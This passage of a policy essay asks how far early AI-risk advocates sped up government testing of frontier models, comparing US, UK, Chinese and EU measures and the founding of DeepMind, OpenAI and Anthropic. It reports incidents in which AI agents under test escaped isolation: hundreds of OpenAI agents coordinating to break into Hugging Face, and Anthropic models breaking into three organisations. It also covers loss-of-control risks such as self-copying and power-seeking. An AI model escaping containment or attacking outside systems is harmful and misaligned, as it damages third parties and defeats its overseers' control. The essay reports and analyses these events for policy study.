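All of it is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing system. The tests cover only hacking. The agencies must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but CAISI does not appear in the text.

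The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. Companies and the public also have no definition of a covered frontier model. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

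Within days of the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while they put the new process in place. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security officials more say over testing. The White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

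Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which includes results on how well the model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 comes from a Chinese company, so the White House may have had less reason to keep the results secret.

### The break-ins

In mid-July a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents were taking a hacking test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, formerly ARC Evals, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during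 its own badly configured tests.

These incidents were shocking, but they came after the order of 2 June, so they can't have prompted it. They didn't noticeably speed up the process it created either. The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August, and a White House official said the agencies had met it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government had still not released the framework.

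The break-ins had more effect in the autumn, when public anxiety about AI was growing and an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a warning about its dangers. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes its "four layers of controls and audits", which include the companies' own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It relies on the companies and their auditors rather than government testers.

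On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" and has ordered the executive branch to use the term (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

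### The state of the testing bodies

By November 2026 the American centre was struggling. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing research, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

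Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help run the centre. The White House was now planning to move three of its senior officials there. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

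UK AISI has more money and has kept publishing. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, against the network of a fictional research company. The test took five months to build, and the newer model solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute still gets access to models before launch. Sunak's party lost power in 2024, and Britain has since changed prime minister again, so support for the institute extends beyond the people who founded it.

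Meanwhile the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had run its own tests. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to find out how criminals could misuse commercial AI, and in spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four models supplied information for an attack after less than 12 hours of testing. Two of the tests concerned a bomb and two an attack on the electrical grid, and outside experts confirmed that the plans were largely workable.

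The GAO needed no agreement with the developers and didn't tell them about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Its work shows that a mainstream institution can test AI on its own initiative once a politician is worried. But it could test only products already on sale, and each only once. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the models. The public did not see the results until 18 November, months after the tests.

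### Could the security agencies have managed alone?

The June 2026 order is strong evidence that security agencies would have started testing eventually. The NSA specializes in hacking and had been helping companies protect AI systems since 2023. The officials who pushed for the order, Bessent and Cairncross, are not early advocates by any definition, and they worked in an administration that had just removed CAISI's director because of his links with Anthropic. They also left CAISI out of the order, although they would have had good reason to give it a role if they had depended on its staff and methods.

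That argument has two weaknesses. First, CAISI's absence from the order may reflect a struggle for control rather than a lack of need, since some officials complained that CAISI was already doing the work. Second, four months later the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISI's senior people. That may be another attempt to control the centre, but officials with an adequate testing staff of their own would have needed them less. According to CNA's report, the centre also has a role in the administration's testing framework.

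The companies' cooperation is harder to explain without the earlier work. By June 2026 all five major developers were giving the government unreleased models, and two had done so since 2024. Their lawyers had dealt with confidentiality, their engineers had prepared versions with weaker safeguards, and the companies had some experience with officials who kept secrets. Under the order, they would do more of this work with different agencies. If the NSA had made the first such request during an alarm, while the Pentagon was in court with one of the developers, some would probably have refused or spent months negotiating.

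Officials also had to find out that Mythos was dangerous. Outsiders can't see an unreleased model's hacking ability, so someone has to test for it and tell the government. By 2026, Anthropic and other developers routinely ran such tests before release, a practice that goes back to ARC Evals and the companies' own safety policies. Without that practice, the government might have learned about these abilities later, from an attack, which would have alarmed officials even more.

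The agencies finished a framework in 60 days, but that speed is also easy to overrate. Nobody outside the agencies has read the framework, and writing one takes much less time than learning to test a model well. UK AISI needed five months to build a single simulated network.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful fact would be when the NSA began testing language models for hacking ability. If it had working tests before Mythos, written without help from CAISI or UK AISI, the agencies would probably have been ready at about the same time anyway. If it started in May 2026 by building on CAISI's tests, the earlier work saved it at least months. The NSA is unlikely to publish this, but congressional investigators could ask for it, and Democrats are due to take control of both chambers.

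Comparing the August framework with CAISI's agreements would also help. If the framework's rules on confidentiality and weaker safeguards repeat those in the agreements, that would show that the security officials built on them. It would be better evidence of what shaped the framework's content than of what determined its date.

Neither Microsoft nor xAI had a testing deal with CAISI before May 2026, and both could disclose how long they took to agree to one. If they signed within a few weeks of Mythos and negotiated mostly from scratch, fear of the model was enough to win companies over. Alarm about Mythos explains much less if they signed a version of the 2024 agreements after long talks that began before Mythos.

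Somebody in the White House knows how officials first heard about Mythos, and that information would help test the sceptical reading. If CAISI or UK AISI warned them, the testing bodies helped cause the alarm that, on the sceptical reading, made those bodies unnecessary. If Anthropic told them directly, the credit goes to company testing, in which early advocates were also closely involved. The sceptical reading would be strongest if an intelligence agency discovered the danger with its own methods.

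### A rough estimate

The table applies the speed-up model to pre-release testing of frontier models, and its probabilities are guesses. The United States column starts in August 2024, when the first two developers agreed to testing, and the Britain column starts in November 2023, when the institute opened. Both end in December 2026. The scenario removes ARC Evals, the early papers and the people from that circle who joined the two governments, but keeps ChatGPT, NIST and the companies.

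| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| At about the same time | 20% | 30% |
| Later | 50%, by two years on average | 50%, by a year and a half on average |
| Not by December 2026 | 30% | 20% |
| Expected speed-up | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

The American figure for "later" is based on the assumption that Mythos or a similar model would have forced the government to act in 2026. The 30 per cent for "not by December 2026" mostly covers cases in which the government would have acted but still be negotiating with companies, so it should shrink if the table covers a longer period. Someone who thinks NIST would have moved from frameworks to testing soon after ChatGPT might prefer 50, 35 and 15 per cent, which gives a speed-up of about one year.

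For the NSA's classified tests alone, the gain is probably much smaller, between zero and one year, because a president frightened of a hacking model would have turned to the NSA anyway.

The value of the extra time is hard to judge because most results on unreleased models are secret. The advocates' effect on what was tested and published is easier to see. Without them, American institutions would probably have produced something like their other work of 2026, with the NSA secretly testing for hacking, NIST grading performance, and the GAO checking products already on the market. In both Britain and the United States, the advocates added a civilian body that tested models for several kinds of catastrophic danger before release and published some of its findings. The British body is well funded and still publishing, but the American one no longer reports its findings publicly. The advocates'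 influence on American testing may not last much longer unless Congress gives the centre a basis in law.

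## What do Chinese and European rules show?

Early advocates helped build both the American and British testing bodies, so we can't learn from those two countries what a government does without such people. Someone who disagreed with Barnett in 2023 suggested looking at China and the European Union, where the advocates had less influence. Similar measures there at about the same time would suggest that governments would have acted early even without the advocates. If those governments did nothing, or something quite different, the advocates probably mattered more.

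A country's rules are not a useful comparison if it copied them, so the Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines don't count. China is a good comparison until about 2022, but a worse one each year since. The European Union is a good comparison for the law it proposed in 2021, but not for its later additions on the most powerful models.

### China's first AI rules

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) says China was the first country to adopt detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI. In August 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the news stories, videos or products a person sees. The final rules took effect in March 2022. Companies must "actively transmit positive energy" and let staff adjust lists of popular topics to fit official values. Users can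 switch the recommendations off. The rules also ban unreasonable price discrimination and protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

Sheehan traces the rules to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm weakened the Communist Party's power to decide which stories people read. The protection for workers instead grew out of a 2020 magazine article, based on research by Chinese sociologists, that described how algorithms exploited and endangered food delivery workers. The article caused a public outcry, and officials added provisions on scheduling within a year.

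The next set of rules covered "deep synthesis", meaning AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Face-swapping videos had made regulators worry about deepfakes, and technology companies persuaded them to use the blander term "deep synthesis". Providers must put a digital watermark in everything their systems generate, add a visible label to any content that could mislead the public, and review users' requests and the results. Officials signed these rules on 25 November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

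People worried about AI catastrophe have no visible part in this history. According to Sheehan, the people who shaped the rules were mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and technology companies' policy staff. Once AI affects something a government already cares about, the government evidently doesn't need advocates worried about catastrophe to start regulating it.

### What Chinese tests look for

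Barnett's critic thought testing was also common sense and that any government would arrive at it. The critic cited China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, enacted in July 2023, which require providers to check their training data and test their models' outputs. This sounds like what ARC Evals had done with GPT-4 a few months earlier, and the critic wondered whether Chinese officials had got the idea from there.

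They probably didn't need to. The 2022 rules on recommendations already required companies to assess the security of any algorithm that could sway public opinion. The rules on synthetic media required a security assessment of tools that edit faces or voices, or that produce content touching on national security or "the nation's image". Chinese regulators were therefore using company assessments before anyone tested GPT-4.

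But the Chinese tests had a different purpose. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the evaluations required in 2023 as mainly a way to keep politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. Zou and Zhang, who have analysed the measures, also think they focus particularly on the safety and security of information content. A model could easily pass such a test and fail ARC Evals' tests for abilities such as copying itself, or the reverse.

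The measures also concern services offered to the public. That scope makes sense for keeping forbidden text from users, but less sense for preventing a model from escaping its developer or helping an employee build a weapon, because those harms can occur before any customer uses the model.

So the critic was right that governments readily turn to testing, but they test for what they already fear, which in China was political content. China relaxed even its content rules somewhat because its economy needed to recover from the COVID lockdowns. The final measures emphasized developing AI as much as making it safe, which the stricter draft had not.

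### From content to loss of control

Chinese officials have since also begun to write about catastrophic risks. In September 2024 TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published a national framework for AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee would not rule out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

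Version 2.0 followed a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including lost jobs, criminals who retrain freely available models, and terrorists who use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 suggests keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, building "circuit breakers" that let people stop a system in an extreme situation, and creating an assessment system for AI safety. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 goes further and says that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, which may take it beyond human foresight and control. In the same document, TC260 calls innovation the first priority.

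None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into compulsory standards faster than American officials would, and Chinese officials began doing this soon after version 1.0. The standards that came into force within the first year covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which the CAC had been regulating since 2022. Sheehan and Singer don't expect content control to stop being the main purpose of the binding rules.

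Officials have moved faster on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines, which list "operational loss of control" among the risks, came out two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have caused them, though it may have influenced what followed. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China has also begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents.

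Agents are commercial products in China, and a company that sells one has to be able to stop it. Mainstream institutions could have reached this part of the debate about AI catastrophe through ordinary product safety, without any theory about the end of humanity. Product safety less easily explains why a standards committee wrote about power-seeking AI in 2024.

### A safety institute that doesn't test

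In February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing universities and research centres, and Singer and colleagues found no sign of separate staff or a budget. UK AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, and its website was only in English. It doesn't test models itself.

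Some of its members do evaluate models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Their evaluations range from checking for content that the government thinks harms China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear.

The network owes much to people who fit the definition of early advocates, except that they are Chinese. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything". Xue Lan, a government adviser, chaired the committee that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s.

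They gained influence by taking part in the international debate. Leading Chinese academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and China sent representatives to the Bletchley summit that November. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an American physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was on a panel whose Chinese members liked the idea of China having its own institute. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute.

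CnAISDA can't serve as an independent case because it exists as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government's support for it probably comes mostly from wanting to take part in global discussions.

### How powerful models got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as evaluating students, and leaving most others nearly unregulated. General-purpose models were not central to the proposal, and they fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use.

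*Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes members of the European Parliament as already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT made the debate more urgent but didn't start it. Late that year the Council, where national governments negotiate, agreed to apply some high-risk duties to such systems and left the difficult details for later. In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The report describes heavy lobbying by companies before the Parliament chose lighter duties for "foundation models" in June. These duties covered foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

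Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It created a new category, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains. The term covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

### Who asked for the duties?

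Some of the pressure came from people with little interest in AI catastrophe. Researchers including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru, known for her work on discrimination by AI, argued in a brief described by MediaWell that the EU's AI Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions signed it. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told Fortune in July 2023 that it focused on AI's role in everyday life rather than on "existential risks" (Vanham, 2023, *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*).

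The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted many of the same duties because of catastrophic risk. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, reports that FLI influenced some of the most disputed parts of the law and that most people agreed it had been effective in Brussels. FLI also joined unions and rights groups in a letter, published by Avaaz, urging negotiators not to settle for voluntary codes.

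Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, gives more weight to the fear of catastrophe than Benifei did. In an interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he blames ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The article adds that FLI called for a six-month pause in AI development and that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned in 2023 that AI might extinguish humanity. Mazzini was in a position to know, but he now doubts whether AI technology should be regulated at all, so he has a reason to present the late additions as a product of panic.

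The dates can reconcile the two accounts. Benifei spoke in July, when the Parliament's text dealt mostly with familiar harms. By December, von der Leyen had given her warning, Biden had signed his order, and Britain had held its summit. The advocates may have had little effect on whether the law covered general-purpose models, but more on the decision to single out the most powerful ones.

Commercial interests could also explain that decision. Google told governments in September that the law should focus on "the most capable foundation models" in high-risk uses. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, backed by their governments, wanted as few duties as possible (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). A threshold based on computing power spares most smaller developers, so negotiators who did not care about catastrophe could have accepted it as a compromise.

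### What the law now covers

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for freely published models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave (Fortune, 2025).

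A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Companies resisted, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that companies that signed the code have since discussed with the Commission how to forecast when future models will pose greater risks.

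In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. On paper, this is much stronger than the American arrangement, under which developers may refuse to let the government test a model. But companies are still responsible for most of the testing, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, questioned how enforceable the law would be.

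The table sets these measures side by side.

| Measure | Date | Main harms targeted | Known role of catastrophic-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on recommendations | In force March 2022 | Unwelcome content, unfair treatment of users and workers | None known |
| Chinese rules on synthetic media | In force January 2023 | Deepfakes, fake news | None known |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Enacted July 2023 | Politically sensitive content | None known |
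| Chinese safety frameworks | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, including loss of control | Chinese scientists raised the subject, but their effect on the text is unclear |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Catastrophic risks, mainly through diplomacy | Central |
| AI Act proposal | April 2021 | Dangerous or unfair uses of AI | No clear role |
| AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | Agreed December 2023 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | FLI lobbied alongside other groups |
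| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Bengio chaired a drafting group |

### How far can the comparison go?

The earlier measures, which had no known help from the advocates, deal with content, fairness and the safety of particular uses. Two large governments had therefore begun to regulate AI before ChatGPT, for reasons of their own. AI regulation in general would have started early without the advocates, and they probably did little or nothing to speed it up.

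The later measures do cover catastrophic risks, but by then neither government was working in isolation. Even the writers of China's first rules had borrowed foreign ideas, studying New York City's requirements on algorithms. After the Bletchley summit, Chinese borrowing extended to ideas about catastrophic risk. In May 2024, developers at a summit in Seoul promised to set limits on dangerous abilities, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, later signed a domestic version of those promises.

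The EU was under American influence in more than one way. In August 2023 the US government suggested edits that would have required experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. Less than six weeks after Biden's order set a computing threshold, the EU agreed on a similar one that was ten times lower. The EU negotiators may have copied the method, or both sides may have listened to the same specialists. Either way, the European threshold isn't good evidence of what the EU would have done alone.

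Because countries copy each other's rules, the differences between those rules are more informative than the similarities. Chinese officials knew about tests for catastrophic abilities, had scientists who could run them, and already required companies to test their models for other things. Yet by October 2026, no binding Chinese rule appears to have required tests for catastrophic abilities. If a general wish to regulate AI naturally led to such requirements, China would have been likely to adopt them.

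The difference may have other causes. Chinese developers were often behind the American leaders and may have seemed less likely to build something dangerous. The government wanted growth, and it can pressure a company without a formal test. It also distrusts the Americans who warn most loudly. When the heads of three American companies called for slower development in September 2026, a China Daily editorial dismissed it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). That distrust hasn't stopped Chinese officials from planning for loss of control, but it may make them reluctant to adopt tests they associate with American companies.

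The comparison therefore supports only part of the sceptical case about American testing. It makes it more plausible that some agency would have begun testing language models within a year or two of ChatGPT, whoever was advising the government, but it gives little reason to think the agency would have checked whether a model could copy itself or help make a biological weapon.

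## Did early advocacy also speed up AI or provoke opposition?

The estimates for chip controls, theft and testing are for a world with the same AI companies but without the early advocates who worked on policy or security. But some of the first people to worry about superintelligence also encouraged, funded or founded the companies whose models governments now test. If they sped up AI, they also caused the safety gaps to appear earlier. Critics also say that campaigns for safety rules provoked opposition the rules would not otherwise have faced.

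### What disappears with the advocates

Without early advocates, safeguards would probably come later, but the AI they guard against might also come later. The table uses invented dates to show the difference this makes.

| | A dangerous ability appears | A safeguard is ready | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the advocates | 2026 | 2025 | None |
| Without their policy work | 2026 | 2027 | One year |
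| Without them at all | 2027 | 2028 | One year |

The safeguard would have arrived three years later without the advocates, and two years later if they had done everything except their policy work. The extra year did not improve safety, because the advocates also brought the danger forward by a year. In both comparisons, they prevented one year in which the world would have faced the danger without the safeguard.

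The table leaves out what people could have done with another year before the danger appeared. Training security specialists and constructing secure buildings take time however good the models are, so an extra year would have helped. Research that needs a capable model to study would just have started later. A world without advocates would also have had fewer people trying to use the extra year. A fairer way to judge the founders' choice is to imagine that the same people worried just as much but stayed out of building AI. The founders look worse in that comparison because somebody would have used the extra year.

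### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, according to TIME. Legg has led the company's work on AGI safety, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that he considered advanced AI the greatest risk of the century. He was an early advocate, so a world without early advocates would also lack one of DeepMind's three founders.

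Popular histories credit Yudkowsky with introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, an investor who also funded Yudkowsky's institute. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's home and talked to him about chess. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Someone that determined would probably have reached a rich investor without Yudkowsky, though very few investors took AGI seriously in 2010.

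Hassabis also had a reason to build AGI that had nothing to do with fear. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind says that Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein did.

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic because he thought AI was a threat. He told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023) that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but he now thinks he failed. He has said that he keeps his stakes small to avoid speeding the companies up, and his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind. His money could displace other investors' money only if they were ready to invest; otherwise, it sped up the company it funded.

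### OpenAI's emails

The founders of OpenAI explained their motives in emails that became public when Elon Musk sued the company. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects many of them. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was "going to happen anyway", somebody other than Google should do it first. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Musk's reply that evening: "Probably worth a conversation". In June Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement", and the following February Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

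These emails are better evidence than what the founders said later. At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced the whole company to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026) for putting humanity's survival above AI's (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That story helped his case, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

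Some people who have read the emails doubt that fear of AI was necessary for OpenAI's founding. One argued that men like Musk and Altman want to do whatever is most important and believe they can do it best, so Musk would have found another fault with Google even if Page had been more careful about safety. That would explain why the founders showed so little interest in joining a rival's project to improve it. But an ambitious person still has to decide what is most important, and by 2015 both men had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI.

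In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot treats the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had come close to blaming Altman for what he saw as humanity's coming doom. Altman was probably exaggerating to annoy him, but the emails make the claim believable.

OpenAI soon added to the competition for researchers. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman warned him that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. But the competition was already fierce, and one recruit had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. In 2017 researchers at Google, which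 was not founded out of fear of AI, invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals that transformers would keep improving as they got larger.

In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish powerful AI openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another of the founders, replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and later funded CSET, so it deserves some of the blame if OpenAI sped up a dangerous race, as well as some of the credit for the chip controls.

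### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that developers needed to work on safety as well as making models bigger. If they had not been worried about safety, most of them would presumably have stayed at OpenAI or joined another company, leaving one fewer leading developer.

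The advocates' money mattered more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, which is hard to reconcile with his policy of staying small. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor to effective altruism, led the second, of $580 million. Commercial investors might have invested instead, but they had much less reason to before ChatGPT.

Anthropic once held back a model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so one cautious company among several could delay public chatbots by a few months at most.

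### A quieter history

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined how AI would have developed if Yudkowsky had never talked to the founders of the AI labs and nobody had taken AGI seriously. In this story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Language models spread quietly through corporate back offices around 2025 as a dull but profitable product. Hardly anyone trains them on human preferences, because it is expensive. When something goes wrong, companies add monitoring software and keep using the models.

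In one scenario without early advocates, developers discover the value of much larger models years later than they really did. By then chips are better and more plentiful, so progress is very fast. By 2027 companies are secretly using models well beyond GPT-4, and by the time safety seems urgent it is probably too late. On this view, the early advocates sped AI up but also made its arrival less sudden, which gave people time to prepare.

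The writer admits that this is a story, not evidence. Much of its fast ending also depends on a convenient event, in which regulators force ASML to license its best chipmaking technology to other firms and chip production soars. Otherwise, a smaller AI industry would have bought fewer chips, and manufacturers would have had less reason to improve them.

In reply, another forum user guessed that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like ours, with AI six months to a year behind and people paying less attention to the danger. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major news event, and science fiction was full of robots taking over, so the user thought somebody else would have connected the founders and funders slightly later. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone,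 traces concern about AI's threat to human existence back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The first writer objected that technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, as solar power did for a couple of decades.

Both agree that the advocates probably made AI arrive sooner, but they disagree about whether a later arrival would have been safer. People who argue about safety measures also have to choose whether to credit specific people or general conditions. Sceptics say that governments would have tested models anyway, because the danger would have become obvious and many officials cared about security. Altman used the same kind of argument in 2015 to justify starting OpenAI. If it holds for the testing bodies, it may also hold for the laboratories. Anyone who instead credits the chip controls to a few people in the White House should be willing to blame OpenAI's founding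 on a few people in California.

The best argument for treating laboratories and safeguards differently is about incentives. A successful laboratory makes its owners rich, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to outsiders. This suggests that, without early advocates, others would have been more likely to start the laboratories than to develop the safeguards. The argument is persuasive from about 2015, when large companies were already paying researchers very large sums. It is weaker for DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone expected to make money from AGI.

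### Did the campaigns create their own opponents?

Some hostility to the advocates had little to do with any particular law. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg 2023) describes Andreessen's fury at AI "doomers" in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Thiel has also turned against Yudkowsky, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer* quotes recordings of him saying that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

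Leicht is more concerned with opposition to legislation. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Leicht thought the bill's opponents came out of the fight knowing one another and knowing which arguments worked, and would be more effective next time.

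Leicht blamed the timing, because a law against future dangers imposes paperwork at once but improves nobody's life in the near term. To win support for such laws, advocates had described frightening possibilities, such as AI that helps people make diseases, and they lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the models of the time were of limited help. Some of their allies were also easy to attack. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, so opponents could present the bill as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. Leicht would have preferred advocates to focus on building up government testing institutes, which had far fewer opponents.

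Leicht accepted that his own argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, with no moderate harms beforehand to serve as a warning. He added that people who thought they had only one chance to pass a law should, if anything, have pushed harder.

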